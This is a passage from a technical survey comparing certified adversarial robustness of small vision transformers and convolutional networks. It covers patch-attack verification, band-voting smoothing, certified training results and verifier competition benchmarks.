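Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation*, avoid checking the positions one by one. They divide the pixels into fixed groups that don't overlap and let the attacker change at most k groups, each by a Euclidean distance of at most ε. They then replace this choice of groups with one limit on the whole image:

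Σ_g ‖x_g − x₀,g‖₂ ≤ kε,

where x_g contains the pixels of group g. Every permitted attack satisfies this limit, so a proof for all images within it is sound. The limit also admits images in which small changes are spread over many groups. For k = 1, these extra images do not weaken a linear bound, because its minimum still occurs when the whole change falls in one group.

On an adversarially trained digit classifier, the method verified 91% of the samples, while existing methods verified at most 70%. It took less than 3% of the time of a version that searches over the choice of groups, and its worst-case estimate was only 0.34% higher on average.

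These results apply to ReLU networks, not to transformers, and the attack is more limited than an ordinary adversarial patch. Because the groups are fixed, a 5 × 5 square on an 8 × 8 grid may overlap four of them, so the proof would need k = 4. It would also need a large radius. To let 75 pixel values take any value, ε must be about 4.3 if they start at mid-grey and 8.7 if they start at black or white. With a small ε and one group per image patch, the method covers small changes to a few image patches. That would suit a vision transformer well, but the verifier would also need bounds for softmax and the products in attention.

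### Votes from narrow bands

A different approach certifies much larger transformers without bounding attention. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced it, and *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2021) applied it to vision transformers. The classifier predicts a class from one vertical band of the image at a time, with the rest hidden, and then outputs the class predicted for the most bands.

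For CIFAR-10, each band is four pixels wide. A band can start in any of the 32 columns and wraps around at the right edge, so there are 32 votes. If an adversarial patch covers columns 10 to 14, it can appear only in the bands that start in columns 7 to 14. It therefore affects eight votes, and the other 24 cannot change. In general, an adversarial patch m pixels wide affects at most

Δ = m + b − 1

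bands of width b. In the worst case, the attacker takes all Δ votes from the winning class and gives them to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by 2Δ. A lead above 2Δ is therefore a certificate. For m = 5 and b = 4, the lead must be above 16. With 25 votes or more, the winning class always has such a lead, and with 18 or fewer it never does. Between these numbers it depends on how the other classes share the remaining votes.

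The proof covers all 784 positions at once, and the classifier needs only 32 predictions. Unlike noise-based smoothing, this method uses no random sampling, so its certificates have no probability of error. The height of the adversarial patch makes no difference, so a lead above 16 also covers a strip five pixels wide and the full height of the image. A lead above 22 covers any change to a whole 8 × 8 image patch. However, the guarantee applies to the result of the vote, not to the transformer's prediction on the complete image.

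Wider bands show the transformer more of the image, but an adversarial patch then affects more of them. With bands eight pixels wide, a 5 × 5 patch affects 12 votes, so the winning class must lead by more than 24. Salman and colleagues confirmed Levine and Feizi's finding that four pixels is the best width for CIFAR-10, and that certified accuracy drops steeply with wider bands.

Transformers suit this method because they process an image as a set of tokens. Salman and colleagues first add the position vectors, then drop every token whose image patch is completely hidden and run attention on the rest. The remaining tokens still carry their positions, so dropping the others hardly affects accuracy. In a model with 16 tokens, a band four pixels wide leaves four or eight. On ImageNet, where the bands were 19 pixels wide, the transformer ViT-S took 14 seconds to classify 1,024 images, while ResNet-50,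 a convolutional network of similar size, took 149.5 seconds.

### Smoothed transformers beside ResNets

Salman and colleagues compared three vision transformers with three residual convolutional networks, all using bands four pixels wide. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10.

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy | Certified, 2 × 2 | Certified, 4 × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 12 million | 83.6% | 67.0% | 54.2% |
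| ViT-Tiny | 5 million | 85.5% | 70.0% | 58.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 26 million | 86.4% | 71.6% | 59.0% |
| ViT-S | 22 million | 88.4% | 75.0% | 63.8% |
| Wide ResNet-101-2 | 126 million | 88.2% | 73.9% | 62.0% |
| ViT-B | 86 million | 90.8% | 78.1% | 67.6% |

The transformer has higher certified accuracy in all three pairs, even though it has fewer parameters. The difference is 3.0 to 4.2 percentage points for 2 × 2 adversarial patches and 4.3 to 5.6 points for 4 × 4 patches. Another table in the paper assigns the ordinary accuracies differently among ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and ViT-S, but this does not affect the certified figures.

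Salman and colleagues attribute the lead to attention. A transformer can concentrate on the visible band from the first layer, while a convolutional network has to process the hidden pixels and combine distant parts of the band gradually. The transformers classified the bands more accurately, which supports this explanation. But all six models were pretrained on ImageNet, and the transformers and ResNets came from different collections of pretrained models, so differences in pretraining may account for part of the gap.

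The experiments also provide little evidence about transformers with one or two layers. Even ViT-Tiny has about 70 times as many parameters as the networks in the verification competition. Salman and colleagues started from pretrained models, partly because vision transformers are hard to train on CIFAR-10 alone. They enlarged the CIFAR-10 images to 224 × 224 pixels to match the pretraining, although the bands and the certificates refer to the original 32 × 32 pixels. Without pretraining, a small transformer might recognise too little in a four-pixel band for the winning class to have the lead a certificate requires.

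For 5 × 5 adversarial patches on CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi report a certified accuracy of up to about 57.6% with a convolutional network, almost twice the 30.3% that Chiang and colleagues reached with IBP. Ordinary accuracy is also higher, at 83.8% compared with 47.8%. However, Salman and colleagues list only 56.2% for Levine and Feizi's method against smaller 4 × 4 patches. A larger patch cannot be easier to certify for the same voting classifier, so the two figures must come from different settings or one of the patch sizes must be wrong.

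Most later defences also do without bound propagation. *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) divides the leading methods into band-voting defences like these and defences that mask pixels. Masking defences cover different parts of the image in turn, so that at least one mask hides the whole adversarial patch. These methods can use almost any classifier, which has encouraged researchers to choose large ones. The survey *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022) lists PatchVeto, a defence tested on CIFAR-10 with ViT-B/16, which is ViT-B with 16 × 16 image patches. ViT-B has 86 million parameters, more than 1,000 times as many as the competition's transformers.

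## Comparison with convolutional networks of similar size

Smoothed vision transformers certified a few percentage points more of the CIFAR-10 images than ResNets did, while CertViT's transformer certified 24 and 36 percentage points fewer images than two convolutional networks. The two studies used different perturbations, training methods and kinds of proof, so both results can be correct. Neither study ran bound propagation on a transformer with one to three layers.

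### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A fair comparison uses the same data, ε, training method, verifier and verification time limit for both networks. Certificates should be counted over the same images, preferably the whole test set. The two networks should also have similar numbers of parameters and similar accuracy on unperturbed images (clean accuracy).

Clean accuracy should be reported alongside certified accuracy because training can trade one for the other, and some methods lose much less clean accuracy than others for similar certified accuracy. In *CTBench*, Mao and colleagues trained one convolutional network in several ways on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. With plain IBP training, it had a certified accuracy of 35.28% and a clean accuracy of 48.51%. With a mixture of IBP and PGD losses, its certified accuracy was almost the same, at 35.41%, but its clean accuracy rose to 54.28%.

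In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) argue against comparing single results. They search automatically for the settings at which a method can't gain certified accuracy without losing clean accuracy, or the reverse, and compare the resulting curves. They compared training methods this way, but the approach would also work for architectures.

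Both networks also need equally thorough tuning, because they may need different learning rates and schedules. When Mao and colleagues reran IBP training at 2/255 with their own code and better settings, certified accuracy rose from the published 52.85% to 55.99%. A three-point gap between a transformer and a convolutional network could therefore come from tuning alone.

The table applies these criteria to four pairs of published results. Where a cell has two entries, the transformer comes first.

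| Source | Data and perturbation | Training | Clean accuracy | Parameters | Verifier | Images counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and Verma | Same | Same method | Transformer 6 to 7 points lower | 4.1 million; 2.0 to 2.5 million | Same kind of bound | All |
| Salman and colleagues | Same | Different pretraining | Transformer 2 to 3 points higher | Fewer in the transformer | Same voting rule | All |
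| Shi and colleagues | ε = 1/255; 2/255 | PGD for both | Not reported | Not reported | Same | Filtered; not stated |
| Kaulen and colleagues (2025 competition) | CIFAR-10; CIFAR-100 | Mainly PGD; CROWN-based | About 60%; not reported | About 70,000; 2.5 to 3.8 million | Same tools, 100 seconds | Different filters |

Only the first two pairs come close to a fair comparison, and neither involves ε-bounded changes to every pixel. The other two pairs do, but the networks in each pair differ in too many respects to show the effect of the architecture.

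### Counting the operations

A verifier may have to approximate many more operations for an attention layer than for a convolutional layer with a similar number of parameters. For example, an attention layer with three heads and 16 tokens of length 48 has 256 pairs of tokens. Each pair needs 48 multiplications for the scores and 48 for the weighted sum of the values, for a total of 24,576 products of two varying quantities. Softmax adds 768 exponentials and 48 reciprocals, plus 768 products if the verifier multiplies each exponential by the reciprocal of its sum. With 96 hidden units per token, the fully connected part adds 1,536 ReLUs.

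A model with three such layers, a patch embedding and a classifier has about 67,500 parameters. A two-layer model of the same width with 16 × 16 image patches has about 75,600. These totals agree with the 68,000 to 76,000 parameters that Kaulen and colleagues list for the competition's two transformers, although the benchmark description does not give the transformers' widths.

We can compare these transformers with three invented networks of about the same size. The first has three convolutional layers with 4 × 4 filters and 16, 32 and 32 channels, followed by a hidden layer of 80 units. Each convolutional layer halves the height and width of the image. The second has four convolutional layers with 3 × 3 filters and 32, 32, 64 and 64 channels. Only the last two halve the height and width, and the network then averages over all positions. The third is a fully connected network with a single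 hidden layer.

| Network for CIFAR-10 | Parameters | Products | Exponentials and reciprocals | ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 3 layers, 16 tokens | 67,500 | 76,032 | 2,448 | 4,608 |
| Transformer, 2 layers, 4 tokens | 75,600 | 3,168 | 120 | 768 |
| Convolutional, early downsampling | 67,300 | 0 | 0 | 6,736 |
| Convolutional, late downsampling | 66,200 | 0 | 0 | 86,016 |
| Fully connected, 22 hidden units | 67,800 | 0 | 0 | 22 |

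The three-layer transformer has about 12 times as many nonlinear operations as the first convolutional network, but slightly fewer than the second. The two-layer transformer has fewer than either, despite having the most parameters in the table.

Parameter count is a poor guide to the number of ReLUs or products in a network, because both architectures use the same weights many times. A convolutional layer with 32 input channels, 32 output channels and 3 × 3 filters has 9,248 parameters. It feeds 32,768 ReLUs at full resolution, but only 8,192 if it halves the height and width. In a transformer, the number of products grows with the square of the number of tokens, while the attention weight matrices stay the same size. If the three-layer model used 4 × 4 image patches, the number of products in each layer would rise from 24,576 to 393,216. The model would have about 4,600 fewer parameters,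 because each patch would contain fewer pixel values to embed.

The operation count is more informative, but it doesn't show how many operations need approximation or how much each approximation loosens the final bound. For a particular image, many of the 86,016 ReLUs may need no approximation, and training can change that number. Almost every product in attention needs approximation when all pixels can vary. But as the radius falls, the approximation gap shrinks faster for products than for ReLUs, so at a small radius thousands of products can loosen the final bound less than a few hundred ReLUs do.

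### GenBaB on convolutional networks

In their appendix, Shi and colleagues ran GenBaB on a CIFAR-10 ResNet with two residual blocks and GeLU instead of ReLU, trained with PGD at ε = 2/255. GenBaB verified 74 instances, while α,β-CROWN without splitting verified 24. They don't report the number of instances tested or the PGD limit. If they applied the usual cap of 100 filtered instances, GenBaB verified at least 74% of them, compared with 73% to 90% for the paper's four vision transformers at half the radius. Even then, filtered scores for different networks aren't directly comparable.

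Another test used a small convolutional network with ReLUs and 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Shi and colleagues mention no filter for this test, so the result is probably close to certified accuracy in the strict sense. Their best version verified 46.2% of the images, and the older verifier PRIMA verified 44.6%. Five ways of choosing which ReLU to split gave results between 45.0% and 46.2%, so the choice evidently mattered little on this network. The paper does not state ε for the test, so the results can't be compared directly with those for any transformer.

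The MNIST results are easier to compare. Shi and colleagues tested two small convolutional networks on the first 100 test images, again without a CROWN filter.

| Convolutional network on MNIST | ε | Plain CROWN | α,β-CROWN without splitting | GenBaB | PGD limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With sigmoid | 0.014 | 65 | 84 | 92 | 97 |
| With tanh | 0.005 | 55 | 69 | 75 | 98 |

GenBaB verified 90%, 91% and 46% of 500 images for the three MNIST attention models of Wei and colleagues, at a radius of about 0.02. The first two models do about as well as the better convolutional network, though they were tested at a radius about 40% larger. Training probably explains this, since Wei and colleagues trained their models with PGD, whereas Shi and colleagues suspect that networks in the MNIST collection had no robust training. Still, models with attention can have a high certification rate on MNIST.

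Results for other architectures on CIFAR-10 support this. Shi and colleagues trained and tested several in the same way as the vision transformers. GenBaB verified 82 of 100 filtered instances for a feedforward GeLU network with four layers of 100 neurons, but only 39 of 100 when each layer had 500 neurons. For two LSTMs, it verified 20 and 14 of 100. These networks read the image as a sequence of four pieces and, like attention, multiply varying quantities together. They have no ReLUs to split, and splitting their other operations added only four or five proofs.

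These filtered scores are not a basis for ranking the architectures either, but the transformers do not appear unusually hard for GenBaB. It can also leave most of the filtered instances undecided for a wider network without attention.

### ResNets in the competition

VNN-COMP runs the same tools on convolutional networks for CIFAR-100, a collection like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. The benchmark has two ResNets, with 17 and 19 convolutional layers, plus two linear layers each. Each network is tested on 100 images with a limit of 100 seconds per image, the same as for the vision transformers.

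However, the two benchmarks filter images differently. Both remove images that plain CROWN could verify, but the CIFAR-100 benchmark keeps the roughly 18% of instances that have adversarial examples. A perfect verifier could therefore prove only about 164 of the 200 CIFAR-100 instances, compared with perhaps all 200 on the vision transformer benchmark. Proof counts on the two benchmarks would not be comparable even if all other conditions matched.

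Training is a larger difference. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the ResNets were trained with CROWN itself, so they learned to keep CROWN's bounds tight. The transformers were trained mainly with PGD, so a high success rate on the ResNets would partly reflect their training. The task might also make the ResNets harder to verify, because every proof has to rule out 99 other classes instead of nine.

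The overall scores show which tools did best on the convolutional networks, but not how many images they solved. Brix and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN scored 1,200 points over the 12 benchmarks of the regular track in 2024. This is the maximum, so no tool did better on the CIFAR-100 ResNets or on a similar ResNet for Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. In 2025, α,β-CROWN again scored the maximum, 1,600 points over 16 benchmarks, under the rule that allowed a small tolerance for counterexamples.

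The gap between the tools was wider on the transformers. Under the strict rule in 2025, NeuralSAT averaged about 89 points per regular benchmark and PyRAT about 77. On the vision transformers, their proof counts correspond to about 54 points for NeuralSAT and 66 for PyRAT. The regular track mixes image classifiers with controllers and other small networks, so these scores are weak evidence about convolutional networks.

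More teams also have software for convolutional networks than for vision transformers. In 2024, five of the eight teams listed the CIFAR-100 ResNets or all regular benchmarks, while only two tools had results for the vision transformers. In 2025, five of seven teams did so, and three tools had results for the transformers. Transformers are therefore harder to verify in practice partly because fewer developers have built the necessary bounds into their tools.

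### Certified accuracy after certified training

Convolutional networks trained with interval bounds have the highest certified accuracies for ε-bounded perturbations. Mao and colleagues compared six such methods on CNN7, a seven-layer convolutional network standard in this field. They checked the results with MN-BaB, a verifier that combines bound propagation with branch-and-bound, and calculated certified accuracy in the strict sense. The table shows the highest certified accuracy from their own runs at each radius.

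| Dataset and ε | Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | TAPS | 99.16% | 98.58% | 98.52% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | TAPS | 98.56% | 94.66% | 93.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 67.69% | 64.41% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.28% | 36.02% | 35.41% |

TAPS uses intervals in the first part of the network and a PGD attack in the rest, so the overestimate from the intervals and the underestimate from the attack partly cancel. MTL-IBP minimises a weighted average of the PGD and IBP losses. At 8/255, an earlier paper had reported 35.44% for MTL-IBP, so better tuning brought no gain there.

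The curves that Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) found for MTL-IBP and a related method, SABR, improve on the published CIFAR-10 results at 2/255, including those from *CTBench*. SABR generally does best when clean accuracy is the priority, and MTL-IBP when certified accuracy is. Kaulen et al. also found that recent methods had advanced less at larger radii than earlier papers suggested. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, first trains a network against attacks. A second network of the same design then learns to imitate this teacher's internal features during certified training. This improved the balance between clean and certified accuracy for several methods on ReLU networks.

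CNN7's certified accuracy also depends heavily on how it is trained. With PGD training at 2/255, it classified 88.67% of CIFAR-10 images correctly and 72.41% under attack, both higher than with MTL-IBP. But Mao and colleagues list its certified accuracy as approximately zero, because MN-BaB certified none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. Ten images are too few for a precise estimate, since a true rate of 20% would still produce no certificates about one time in nine. Even so, this result is far below the 64.41% that the same architecture reached with MTL-IBP.

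No vision transformer has a comparable published result. The nearest figures in the strict sense come from the one-block models on which Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi tested their softmax bound. They certified 15.0% of 500 grey-scale CIFAR-10 evaluations at ε = 0.005 and 2.6% at 0.01. CNN7 reached 64.41% on colour images at a radius between those two, about 0.008. On MNIST, the one-block models' best certified accuracy for ten digits was about 11% at ε = 0.02, while CNN7 reached 98.52% at 0.1.

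The comparison with the competition's transformers is firmer. Their certified accuracy cannot exceed their clean accuracy, which is at most 62.21%. CNN7's certified accuracy at 2/255 is above that limit, so it is higher than any sound verifier could establish for either transformer, even at 1/255.

However, CNN7 in its usual form for CIFAR-10 has about 17 million parameters and 230,000 ReLUs, which makes it more than 200 times as large as either transformer. No published study appears to have used the same certified training method on a convolutional network and a vision transformer of about 70,000 parameters each, and then verified both. MTL-IBP would be a natural choice for such a test, because the competition's IBP_3_3_8 was trained with a similar mixture of losses. Training both networks with a range of weights for the IBP loss would show whether one has the advantage at every level of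 clean accuracy or only at some.

### An exact comparison on a driving task

A comparison of certificates always depends partly on the verifier. Liao, Cheng and colleagues avoided this dependence by calculating the exact robustness of their transformers, which used sparsemax instead of softmax. Sparsemax subtracts the same threshold from every attention score and replaces negative results with zero, with the threshold set so that the weights add up to one. For example, scores of 1, 0.5 and 0 become weights of 0.75, 0.25 and 0.

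For a fixed set of zero weights, sparsemax is a linear function of the scores. Integer variables can represent the choice of zeros, and the products in attention become quadratic constraints. Liao, Cheng and colleagues passed the resulting optimisation problem to a solver to find the largest perturbation the network can withstand. They compared transformers with multilayer perceptrons (plain fully connected networks) on a lane-departure warning task and found that the transformers were not necessarily more robust.

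This result is useful evidence because loose bounds cannot explain it, but it bears only indirectly on image classifiers. The other networks were not convolutional, and the task was not to classify images with hundreds or thousands of varying pixel values. Sparsemax may also change robustness itself, because a token with zero weight can change slightly without affecting the output of attention, whereas softmax gives every token some weight. Exact solvers become impractical as networks grow, so they can't simply replace bound propagation on the CIFAR-10 models.

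### Attack resistance, verifiability and certified accuracy

Three claims are easy to confuse: that transformers resist attacks better than convolutional networks, that they are harder to verify, and that they reach lower certified accuracy. Certified accuracy is accuracy under attack minus the share of images the verifier leaves undecided, so a transformer could be harder to verify and still have the higher certified accuracy. For example, a transformer with 70% accuracy under attack and 10% of images undecided would have a certified accuracy of 60%, while a convolutional network with 62% accuracy under attack and 4% undecided would have 58%.

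The published results for small models give little support to the claim that transformers resist attacks better than convolutional networks. A PGD-trained CNN7 withstands attacks at 2/255 on 72.41% of CIFAR-10 images, more than either competition transformer classifies correctly without an attack. The difference in size could explain this, so the results don't establish that convolutional networks are more robust.

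The claim that transformers are harder to verify has somewhat more support. With CertViT training on CIFAR-10, the undecided share was 9.6 percentage points for the transformer and 0.7 and 5.9 for the two convolutional networks, though the doubts about that method's bounds apply here too. The operation counts also support the claim for models with many tokens, but not for a model with four. Training can matter more than either architecture or operation count. At 2/255, the undecided share for CNN7 was 3.3 points with MTL-IBP. With PGD training, it was probably most of the 72.41%, judging by the ten images.

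Convolutional networks hold the records for certified accuracy under ε-bounded changes to all pixels, but those networks are much larger and their training was designed for certification. The smoothed transformers' lead over ResNets is consistent with this, because the transformers' certificates require no bounds on attention.
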